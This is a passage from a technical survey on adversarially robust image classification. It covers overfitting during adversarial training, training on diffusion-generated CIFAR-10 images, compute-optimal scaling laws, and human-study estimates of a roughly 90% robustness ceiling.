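**The model may be too small.** New samples keep the gradient unbiased, but they don't let a small network represent features beyond its capacity. With Lee and Chung's largest network, WRN-34-10, 1,559 training images (3%) were misclassified by all 60 models, compared with 8,979 (18%) for the small MobileNet-V2. In a single pass, the small network would still misclassify such images, but it couldn't gain by memorizing the noise in each, so its robust accuracy would probably level off instead of falling. Some of the harm that Xu and colleagues found from atypical images might also remain, because training on a new image of a plate that looks like an apple still changes the features that separate the two classes. They trained their models for 200 epochs, so their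 results can't show how much of the harm came from repetition.

Even when all the premises hold, training lowers the robust loss, which doesn't guarantee a lower robust error. The two usually move together, but a model can reduce its average loss by becoming more confident on easy images without becoming more accurate on hard ones.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure in training with single-step attacks such as FGSM. The model still does well against the single-step attack, but its accuracy under PGD collapses. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had the same kind of gap between its accuracy under single-step and iterative attacks.

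Robust overfitting is a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting, despite the similar name. Rice and colleagues saw both when they trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM from random starting points. With an attack step of 10/255, long training led to catastrophic overfitting. With a step of 7/255 it didn't, but robust error still rose from 53.7% at its best to 59.8% at the end. They point out that running a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting doesn't show up on those images.

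This difference suggests that catastrophic overfitting doesn't need repetition. The model fails under PGD even on images it has trained on, so the cause can't be a gap between familiar and new images. Instead, the weights change so that the single-step attack no longer finds harmful perturbations, which doesn't require seeing any image twice. In single-pass training, the loss on each new batch would still match the test loss under FGSM and could stay low even as the model failed under PGD.

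It is an open question whether repetition makes the collapse more likely. Rice and colleagues had to train for a long time before it appeared, but longer training on CIFAR-10 increases both the number of updates and the number of repeats. A direct test would compare two FGSM runs with the same number of draws and the same learning rates, one on new images and the other on repeated ones. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

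The problem still matters for fast training methods. *SORA* (2026) argues that many of them require a lot of hidden tuning, often to avoid catastrophic overfitting. This tuning takes especially large amounts of compute when a single run covers billions of images. An occasional PGD attack on one training batch takes little compute by comparison and can detect a collapse during the run.

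## Generated images as a supply of new samples

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a long training run has to repeat them unless researchers add more. Researchers first took extra images from the web, and later generated them with models trained only on CIFAR-10.

### From web photographs to generated images

Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs without reliable labels. They used an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to predict each image's class, then trained the robust model on the images with these predicted labels, known as pseudo-labels. This can work because ordinary classification needs much less data than robust classification, so a classifier that attacks easily fool can still label unaltered images well.

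Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that the best network at that time reached 65.87% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with extra web images and 57.14% without them. The maintainers of 80 Million Tiny Images had already withdrawn the dataset because it contained offensive pictures.

The same research group replaced the web photographs with the output of a diffusion model, first in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. With 100 million images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10%, slightly more than the best result with web images. That run made about 100 million draws, so it used each generated image at most once on average.

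Wang, Pang and colleagues kept almost the same training program but used a newer diffusion model, EDM, and reached 70.69%. Training with the better generator also required fewer images. A network with 36 million parameters (WRN-28-10) reached 63.35% with 1 million EDM images and 400 epochs of 50,000 draws. The same kind of network had needed 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs to reach 63.38%. Their set of 50 million images is now widely used, and several leading CIFAR-100 entries on RobustBench use 50 million synthetic images.

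### Making the images

The procedure has changed little since 2021:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training images.
2. Generate images and label them. An unconditional generator produces images of any class, so the classifier has to supply pseudo-labels. A class-conditional generator produces an image of a requested class, which then serves as the label.
3. Optionally, score the images with the ordinary classifier and discard those it is least sure about.
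4. Train the robust model on batches that mix real and generated images in a fixed proportion.

If r is the share of real images in each batch, the last step minimizes

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\ell(\theta, x, y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\ell(\theta, \tilde{x}, \tilde{y})\big]$$

where ℓ is the loss under attack and ỹ is the label from step 2. In principle the program could generate a fresh image for every draw, which would make the generated part of training exactly single-pass. Gowal and colleagues generated the images in advance because that was more efficient, and this is why generated images get repeated at all.

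However, generating new images takes processor time. Based on the running times Wang and colleagues report, generating one image took about 0.03 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. One training draw took about 0.017 seconds of processor time for WRN-28-10 and 0.095 seconds for WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters. A new image therefore takes nearly twice as much processor time as a training draw for the smaller network, but only a third as much for the larger one. Other researchers can reuse a published set without generating it again.

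### How many real images to keep

Real images are scarce, and the plentiful generated ones don't quite match their distribution, so the best mix of the two depends on how good the generator is. Gowal and colleagues tried an extremely crude generator that fits a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the pixel values of each class. Its samples are coloured blurs, and the best batches contained 80% real images. For EDM images, Wang and colleagues settled on 30% real images with 1 million generated ones and 20% with more. With 5 million images, 20% was better than 30% in all three comparisons, but by no more than 0.2 points.

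Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, do best with even fewer real images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one for 1,000 epochs on the 50 million generated images from Wang and colleagues, varying the mix of real and generated images. They used the final weights, without early stopping. Each run made 50 million draws, so each image was used the following number of times on average.

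| Share of real images | Uses of each real image | Uses of each generated image | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | none | 56.85% |
| 90% | 900 | 0.1 | 62.63% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.5 | 71.29% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.8 | 73.52% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.9 | 73.77% |
| 0% | none | 1.0 | 73.56% |

Replacing only a tenth of the draws with generated images raised robust accuracy by almost six points, although the model still used every real image 900 times. Training on generated images alone, each used about once, gave a robust accuracy 0.2 points below that of the best mixture.

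### Varying the number of generated images

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of distinct generated images, training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs in every run. With 30% real images, training draws generated images 14 million times and uses each real image about 120 times, compared with 400 times in the run without generated images. Accuracies are under AutoAttack, and "best" refers to the epoch with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on held-out images.

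| Generated images | Uses of each | Best epoch | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
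| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy fell by nine points after its peak. With them, the fall shrank from about seven points to less than one as the number of times each image was seen dropped from 280 to 70, and it disappeared at 28. Every run had the same number of draws and the same learning rates, so longer training can't explain the difference. With the number of draws fixed, fewer repeats also means more distinct images, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

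The best epochs give a rough estimate of how much repetition is too much. The four runs that overfitted reached their best epoch after using each image, real or generated, an average of 91, 86, 91 and 73 times. The run with 500,000 generated images ended after an average of 36 uses and never declined. Wang and colleagues also trained without generated images for 400 and 800 epochs with larger batches, and accuracy peaked at epochs 86 and 88. These peaks were close even though the learning rate fell more slowly in the longer run, so the learning rate schedule probably doesn't determine their timing. Rice and colleagues found a similar peak on CIFAR-10, at about 100 uses, but their SVHN run declined after nine, so the threshold doesn't carry over to other datasets.

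Repeating images limits accuracy even when accuracy never falls during training. Accuracy with the set of 1 million images ended about one point below accuracy with the set of 50 million, a gap much larger than the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.12 points). This comparison is confounded because Wang and colleagues filtered the 1 million images but not the larger sets. The gap between 1 million and 5 million images grew with longer training. With the same share of real images, accuracy was 0.7 points higher with 5 million after 400 epochs and 1.4 points higher after 800. By epoch 800, the model had used each image in the smaller set 28 times, compared with 5.6 times in the larger set.

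Sets of more than 5 million generated images added little at 400 epochs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. Training length was also a limit, since a run that draws generated images 14 million times can't use most of a set of 50 million.

### Longer training

With enough generated images, longer training helps again. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network for different lengths of time, using 20 million generated images and 20% real ones.

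| Epochs | Uses of each generated image | Uses of each real image | Final AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | 80 | 63.84% |
| 800 | 1.6 | 160 | 65.63% |
| 1,200 | 2.4 | 240 | 66.60% |
| 1,600 | 3.2 | 320 | 67.10% |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 400 | 67.17% |
| 2,400 | 4.8 | 480 | 67.30% |

Final accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the best in all of these runs. The model used each photograph up to 480 times without harm, whereas training on the photographs alone became harmful after about 90 uses. Adding new images to the batches evidently counteracts memorization of the old ones. A plausible reason is that learning features peculiar to one photograph raises the loss on the generated images, which make up four-fifths of the samples drawn.

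Wu and colleagues extended this work with vision transformers. Their large model, with 302 million parameters, reached 72.17% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. The 10,000-epoch run used each of the 50 million generated images about eight times and each real image about 2,000 times. Its accuracy exceeded the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with a convolutional network and 300 million images from better generators.

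Earlier attempts to make vision transformers robust on CIFAR-10 had failed to match convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues blame overfitting, and the 56.85% in their run without generated images supports this. The optimiser also mattered. Their smaller transformer reached 94.35% clean accuracy with Lion but only 75.06% with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for convolutional networks. Lion made almost no difference to WRN-28-10.

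### Image quality

Researchers usually judge a generator by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's features on generated and real images. A lower FID is better. Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of denoising steps in EDM, and trained a WRN-28-10 on 1 million images from each setting.

| Steps | FID, class-conditional | AutoAttack accuracy | FID, unconditional | AutoAttack accuracy |
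|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Robust accuracy was highest where FID was lowest for both kinds of generator. Even the very poor images made in five steps gave better results than no generated images. Labels seem to matter separately from FID, since class-conditional images made in ten steps had a worse FID than unconditional images made in 20 steps but gave higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%). The likely reason is that a classifier assigned the labels of the unconditional images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was 96.15%.

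FID can also rank generators in the wrong order. Gowal and colleagues compared several generators, each trained only on CIFAR-10, using 1 million images from each and the best mixture of real and generated images. These included StyleGAN2 and BigGAN, which are generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. They also included VDVAE, a variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images from a compressed code.

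| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM, but training on its images gave 2.6 points less robust accuracy. A generator that reproduced its training images would get a nearly perfect FID but supply no new samples.

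### Why BigGAN images helped so little

In another experiment, Gowal and colleagues trained only on generated images and measured robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 test images and new images from the same generator. The model trained on DDPM images scored 58.43% on CIFAR-10, 5.74 points lower than on new DDPM images. The model trained on BigGAN images classified about 95% of new BigGAN images correctly under attack, but scored only 43.34% on CIFAR-10, a gap of 51.61 points.

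This gap arose because BigGAN images are too easy and don't represent the photographs well. Robust overfitting in the usual sense can't explain it, because the model did extremely well on BigGAN images it had never seen. Drawing a new BigGAN image at every step would therefore have left most of the gap, and a validation score on new BigGAN images would not have revealed it.

Low diversity is a likely cause. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images each from the generator, the training set and the test set, and found each generated image's nearest neighbour in an image classifier's feature space. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would come from each set. For DDPM, 42% were other generated images, and the rest were split evenly between training and test images. For BigGAN, 70% were other generated images, so its images must either resemble one another too closely or lie far from real photographs.

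Filtering may have widened the gap between the BigGAN and DDPM results. Gowal and colleagues kept only the 20% of BigGAN images that the ordinary classifier scored highest, but didn't filter the DDPM images this way. Selecting for confidence tends to remove unusual and difficult images, and the FID of the BigGAN set rose from 11.07 to 13.78 after filtering. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from BigGAN itself.

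Altering existing images is a poor substitute for generating new ones, and the same nearest-neighbour test helps explain why. For images made by Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. When Wang and colleagues trained with 1 million EDM images, none of five more elaborate alterations improved robust accuracy over ordinary cropping and mirroring.

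### Can a generator add information?

A generator trained on 50,000 photographs can't provide more information about the population of images than those photographs contain, because random numbers and further processing can't create such information (a result known as the data-processing inequality). In principle, some other method could therefore use the photographs alone to match any result a classifier achieves with the generated images.

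This objection is decisive in the artificial problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied. Their classifier averages the training samples after correcting for the label. A generator fitted to the same samples would centre its distribution on that average. Averaging a million generated samples then returns the original average plus a little noise, so the classifier does not improve. Carmon and colleagues proved that real unlabelled samples do help in this problem, because they contain new information about the true centre.

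Neural networks on CIFAR-10 are different because adversarial training makes poor use of the photographs. It reaches about 54% and then starts to memorize them. The data-processing inequality limits the best possible method, and nothing suggests that 54% is close to that limit. A generator learns other things from the same photographs, such as how a horse's shape and colour can vary, and the classifier can learn them from its samples. Even the Gaussian blurs added 0.93 points, though they contain only the averages and correlations of pixel values in the training set.

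Gowal and colleagues worked out conditions under which training on generated images is as good as training on the true distribution. For a model of unlimited capacity, three are enough:

- The labelling classifier is correct on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an altered image, within the attack budget of a realistic one, that fools the labelling classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing images in every region of realistic images.

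The second condition rules out conflicting labels, so the model can reach zero robust error on the generated images. If those images cover all realistic ones and have correct labels, zero robust error on them implies zero robust error on real images. The generator therefore doesn't have to produce each kind of image as often as it appears in real data. These frequencies do matter for a model with limited capacity, because it can't fit every image, which is why better generators help in practice.

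No real system meets these conditions exactly, but the method tolerates large violations. When Gowal and colleagues labelled DDPM images with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy. It reached 60.73% when the classifier was 95.68% accurate, and 54.44% without generated images.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) reached a similar conclusion with statistical theory in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* In their analysis, a good generator helps greatly when the attack is strong, and a poor one still helps somewhat. They also proposed weighting the generated data by its quality during training. Such theories usually cover simple models. Xing (2025) extended this work to two-layer networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* and found that these networks predict about as well as a linear model with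 a suitable penalty on its weights.

Wang and colleagues tested generators with and without outside data on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100,000 training images in 200 classes. With 1 million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 23.40%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, it reached 31.30%. The two runs had the same length and batch size, though the second used 20% real images instead of 40%. These results support the objection's claim that outside data is more valuable, but they also show that a generator can help without it.

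Some of the gain on CIFAR-10 may be specific to its test set. Pan, Tang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that synthetic images are so similar to the test images that they may inflate robustness scores. The generators were not trained on the test images, and DDPM images were no closer to the test images than to the training images. A good model of the population that both sets come from would be expected to produce this similarity. Because of it, a high score on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of robustness on photographs from other sources.

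Generated images don't make a classifier robust without adversarial training. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that models trained in the ordinary way on synthetic images were significantly more vulnerable to attack than models trained on real ones. Generated images can also lower clean accuracy. *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) describes earlier work in which an ordinary ImageNet classifier was less accurate than one trained only on real images once synthetic images outnumbered real ones by more than four to one. The paper attributes the decline to a generator fine-tuned too closely on ImageNet, and reports that generating more varied images prevented it.

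### Overfitting on ImageNet despite synthetic data

Generated images at first did little for robustness on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues used them to raise robust accuracy only from 44.44% to 45.30% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. ImageNet already has 1.28 million real images, and its images are larger and span 1,000 classes, which makes them harder to generate.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack by using more synthetic data and a larger model. The loss began to oscillate during training, which led to overfitting, and they had to change the training strategy to counteract it.

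A model can therefore still overfit a large synthetic dataset, because the dataset may be small compared with the number of draws. The standard ImageNet run by Wang, Li and colleagues makes 256 million draws, so a model trained only on 20 million synthetic images would use each about 13 times. Oscillation also suggests unstable updates, like the abrupt gradient changes that Dong and colleagues found, which can occur even if no image is repeated. Measuring the loss on newly generated images would help distinguish the two explanations. If it stays low while the loss on real test images rises, the problem is the generator's images. If it rises while the loss on previously used images keeps falling, the model is memorizing. If the loss rises on all three sets of images, the updates are probably too large or too noisy.

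### Using the generator for more than extra images

Most generators aim to imitate the training set, but the most realistic images aren't necessarily the most useful for robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) therefore steers the diffusion model during generation with a contrastive loss that favours images that are easier to tell apart. The BigGAN results suggest this is risky, because a model learns little about real photographs from images that are too easy to classify.

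*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as well as its images. These representations were diverse and partly robust to attack. Training the classifier to align its own representations with them consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets and settings, beyond the gain from synthetic images. The alignment gives the classifier more to learn from each image than a class label alone, which could be especially useful when it sees the image only once.

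## Dividing compute between model size and new samples

A generator can supply more images than any training run can use, so compute becomes the limit. The same amount of compute can train a large network on a few million images or a small one on hundreds of millions. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the split that gives the most robust model. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the resulting losses.

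### What the training runs varied

The experiments used eight wide residual networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters. The training images came from seven generator settings. Five used EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 denoising steps, one used PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and one used Discriminator Guidance (DG), in which a second network steers the diffusion model towards realistic images. FID ranged from 35.54 for five-step EDM to 1.65 for DG. For four settings, the team generated 100 million images each and trained on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million of them. For the other three, they stopped at 30 million. This gave 232 combinations of network and dataset, none of which included real photographs.

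Apart from a few accidental repeats, each run used each image once, so D, the number of training images, has a single meaning. If the runs had repeated images, a longer run might have lowered the loss because the model saw more distinct images or because it made more updates on old ones, and the fit would have combined the two effects. The tenth use of an image also helps less than the second, so the formula would have needed another variable for repetition.

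In single-pass runs, adding images also adds weight updates, so the scaling law's estimate of what a new image is worth includes the benefit of the extra updates. The law therefore can't show whether a run of 100 million draws (images used in training, counting repeats) needs 100 million distinct images or would do nearly as well with 50 million used twice. Experiments by Wang, Pang and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from the updates. With draws fixed at 20 million, going from 1 million to 10 million distinct generated images raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points. Doubling the number of draws from a set of 20 million images raised it by 1.8 points.

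Compute is measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. For these networks it came to

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

where N is the number of parameters, with an error of at most 1% in every run. The usual figure for language models is 6ND, where D counts tokens. The attack makes each draw nine times as expensive as in ordinary training, and a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average. Together these account for the difference.

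### The loss formula

The main formula splits the loss on attacked test images into three parts:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

The first part shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. E' is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Here α and β are fitted exponents, unrelated to the attack's step size and the TRADES weight. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Image quality enters through the other two constants:

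$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

Poorer images raise the floor E'. They also lower B', which means only that there is less to gain from adding more of them.

Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million draws. If every draw had been a distinct image of DG quality, the network's limited size would contribute 0.06 to the loss, the limited number of images 0.08, and the floor 0.56. Four-fifths of the loss would therefore remain however much compute was used to train on images of this quality.

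To turn a loss into an accuracy, the team fitted a straight line to their DG models:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For the loss of 0.70 in this example, the line predicts an accuracy of about 74%, close to the network's actual 73.71% under AutoAttack. However, the team fitted the line to accuracies under their 40-step attack, which needs less compute and tends to give slightly higher accuracies than AutoAttack.

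### Three ways to fit the data

The formula above is the second of three approaches, all modelled on earlier work with language models.

At each level of compute, Approach 1 picks the run that has reached the lowest loss and records its network size N and number of images D. Power laws fitted to these values show how the best N and D grow with compute. The method uses no formula for the separate parts of the loss. It also doesn't use FID, so each generator setting needs its own fit.

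Approach 2 first fits A, B, E and the two exponents to runs on DG images, then holds them fixed and fits the effect of FID using runs on three EDM settings. It predicted the losses of runs on two settings left out of the fit, six-step EDM and PFGM++. The fit was poor when the team included the worst images, which came from five-step EDM.

Approach 3 deals with the worst images by replacing the middle term with

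$$\left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}$$

where Q and κ are further fitted constants. As D grows, B/D goes to zero but the second part stays, so extra images stop helping at a point that depends on their quality. With the published constants, the two parts are equal at roughly 300,000 images for five-step EDM and a billion for PFGM++. The smallest run used 5 million images, so on five-step EDM every run was already past the point where more images help much.

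### Splitting a larger budget

The best network size grows as FLOPs^a and the best number of images as FLOPs^b, with a + b close to 1. In Approach 2 the exponents follow from α and β:

$$a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \approx 0.48, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \approx 0.52$$

If both exponents were exactly 0.5, a compute budget 100 times larger would make the optimal network 10 times larger and the optimal number of images 10 times higher. The Chinchilla study found roughly the same rule for language models, using the same kind of formula.

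When the images are poorer, the best split of compute shifts towards a larger network. Approach 1 gave a = 0.73 and b = 0.27 for five-step EDM, so the best use of 100 times the compute is a network about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as many images. For PFGM++, the same approach gave 0.56 and 0.43, or about 13 times and 7 times. Approach 2 can't reproduce this change because its exponents don't depend on FID. In its formula, poorer images only make the best network larger by the same factor at every budget, which for DG images is about 1.8 compared with hypothetical perfect ones.

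### Smaller networks and more images

Someone who plans to use a model heavily may prefer a smaller one, because it takes less compute every time it classifies an image. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how many more images a smaller network needs to reach the same loss. Halving the best network size takes about 10% more training compute in total. Since each draw now takes half as much, the run needs 1.1 / 0.5 = 2.2 times as many images. (The published constants, which are rounded, give slightly more: 14% and 2.3 times.)

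By the same formula, a network a quarter of the best size needs about eight times as many images and twice the compute to reach the same loss. Below about a twentieth of the best size, no number of images can make up the difference, because the loss added by shrinking the network exceeds any reduction from more data.

Even these figures are probably optimistic for small networks. Networks with fewer than 100 million parameters did worse than the law predicted when trained on more than 10 million good images, and the team left those runs out of the fits for Approaches 2 and 3. Including them barely changed Approach 2's constants, but they are the runs that resemble a small network trained for a long time.

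The compute formula also leaves out image generation. Judging by the timings from Wang, Pang and colleagues, generating a new EDM image takes about as much processor time as training an 80-million-parameter network on one image once. Generating every image for a single use would roughly double the run's compute. This favours somewhat larger networks than the law gives, or using each image two or three times, unless a large set already exists and many runs can share it.

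### The models trained on this advice

All three approaches indicated that the previous record holder, a 267-million-parameter network from Wang, Pang and colleagues, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a 79-million-parameter network on the same budget, which was enough for about 340 million draws.

| | Earlier record | Compute-optimal network |
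|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-70-16 | WideResNet-82-8 |
| Parameters | 267 million | 79 million |
| Draws | 100 million | about 340 million |
| Clean accuracy | 93.25% | 93.11% |
| AutoAttack accuracy | 70.69% | 71.59% |

The smaller network was about a point more robust. Some of that gain may be due to the data, since the new run also had more distinct images, some from better generators. The team also compared several of their own networks at this budget and found that robust accuracy fell as the networks got larger, which supports the law more directly. Another of their networks matched the earlier record with 20% less compute.

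Another run trained only on generated images, without the real photographs that the others mixed in. It used 100 million images from each of the three best generator settings, saw each image once, and reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% clean accuracy. This was the first single-pass run on generated images alone to beat the previous record.

### The CIFAR-10 record

The largest run, with 366 million parameters and more than 10²¹ FLOPs, set the record of 73.71%. Its model still ranks first on RobustBench, and it also ranks first among the models tested in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The leaderboard has grown slowly since, and the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from it for this perturbation budget all date from 2024 or earlier.

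Two higher AutoAttack scores have been reported. The same network scores 75.28% with MeanSparse, an operator added after training to suppress small variations in the network's internal features. RobustBench ranks this version second because an attack adapted to the operator lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with their large vision transformer, though one of their tables gives 74.94%. Their result isn't on the leaderboard, but among published AutoAttack results for models trained this way, it is the highest that no stronger attack is known to have lowered.

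The transformer also provides a test of the scaling law. It was trained on as many draws as the 73.71% network, but from only 50 million distinct images of slightly lower quality. Given its size and image quality, and ignoring the repeats, the law for wide residual networks predicts about 73%. The transformer scored two points higher, even with the repeats. So the law's constants don't carry over to other kinds of network, and a larger supply of distinct images isn't the only way to improve accuracy. But the transformer needed more compute, roughly one and a half times as much per draw as the 73.71% network, judging by the figures for its smaller version.

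Researchers can also improve results without new images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, a network trained on 1 million generated images reached 63.35% after 400 epochs and 63.96% after 800. Aligning its internal features with the diffusion model's raised the 400-epoch result to 64.09%. Like the transformer's gain, this one comes from a change that the law's three variables don't cover.

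According to the same paper, image quality may not be the main reason generated images help, since they may simply be easier to classify than real ones. The scaling law uses FID to measure quality. FID ranked generators well in these experiments, where all seven settings came from closely related methods, but it was less reliable in the comparison by Gowal and colleagues, whose generators differed more. The law is therefore a poor guide to very different generators.

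### The predicted ceiling near 90%

At an FID of zero, the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 90% on the straight line. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that no amount of compute would bring a network much above that level. With PFGM++ images, the floor is 0.56 and the maximum robust accuracy is about 84%.

Accuracy rises slowly towards the ceiling as compute grows. Starting from the record 73.71% run, the formula gives about 76% for ten times the compute and 78% for a hundred times, with the extra compute split evenly between a larger network and more images. Reaching human accuracy, which the team also puts at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times the compute of the record run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. The formula also implies a network with several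 trillion parameters, trained on tens of trillions of distinct small images.

An estimate this far outside the data depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Even at 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the record run, the three approaches give different predictions. The losses below are the published predictions for PFGM++ images, and the accuracies come from applying the straight line to those losses.

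| Approach | Predicted loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs | Corresponding robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best run at each level of compute) | 0.50 | 88% |
| 2 (formula with FID) | 0.61 | 80% |
| 3 (data term that levels off) | 0.63 | 79% |

Bartoldson and colleagues describe the results of the three approaches as similar, which is fair for how to split a budget at present scales but not for how far scaling can go. Approach 1 has no floor, so its predicted loss falls without limit. The other two have a floor because their formulas include one, and its height is extrapolated. Approach 3 puts the floor for perfect images at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling from 90% to 87%.

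Two other steps towards the 90% figure are extrapolations. No generator in the study had an FID below 1.65, so the last six points, from 84% to 90%, depend on the fitted curve continuing smoothly to an FID of zero. The relationship between loss and accuracy must also stop being linear somewhere, since the fitted line gives 126% accuracy at zero loss. The line fits the observed models very well (R² = 0.98), but none of them came near 90% accuracy.

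The claim that further gains will take much more compute is much safer than the predicted ceiling of 90, because it assumes only that the curve stays roughly as flat as it already is. The team studied people to test separately whether the ceiling exists and where it lies.

### Images that no longer fit their label

A perfect score is impossible if the attack can turn a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog. The benchmark still counts "horse" as the right answer, so it marks a person or network that answers "dog" wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues call such pictures invalid adversarial data.

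In the human study, three people and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then classified the original images. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The rule required high confidence for a single correct answer because people often guess correctly among ten classes even when they can't clearly see the object. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid.

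In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. These "deceptive" images seem to show a clear object other than the labelled one. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

The 90.46% estimate of human accuracy assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and adds the average number they got right among the other 2,629. This implies that people classified about 64% of those 2,629 correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues report that human accuracy on them was 25% lower than on the originals of the same images. If this means percentage points, people also got about 11% of those originals wrong, which is 3% of the whole test set. The attack would then account for only about 6.5 of the 9.5 points by which people fell short of 100%. Some CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognize at 32 by 32 pixels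 even without an attack.

The close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling is therefore weaker support than it looks. The human figure includes mistakes on unaltered images, and the predicted ceiling would be 87% with a different formula. The participants were also members of the research team who knew what the study was about, and three people are too few to estimate how much human accuracy varies.

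The attack was also aimed at the network, not at people, so the 90% figure doesn't compare the two on equal terms. An attack optimized directly against human vision might fool people more often, in which case the figure would overstate human robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues note this limitation too.

Other experiments support the basic finding. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) had randomly selected raters classify images altered to fool different networks. Alterations designed against ordinary networks hardly affected people, but those designed against adversarially trained networks changed what people saw. At the largest budget reported, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. The study used a different measure of distance and much larger pictures, so its rates don't transfer to CIFAR-10. *A Note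 on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives an anecdote at the usual budget of 8/255, in which people at a lecture saw attacked images with a short list of classes and chose the attacker's target class, as the model had.

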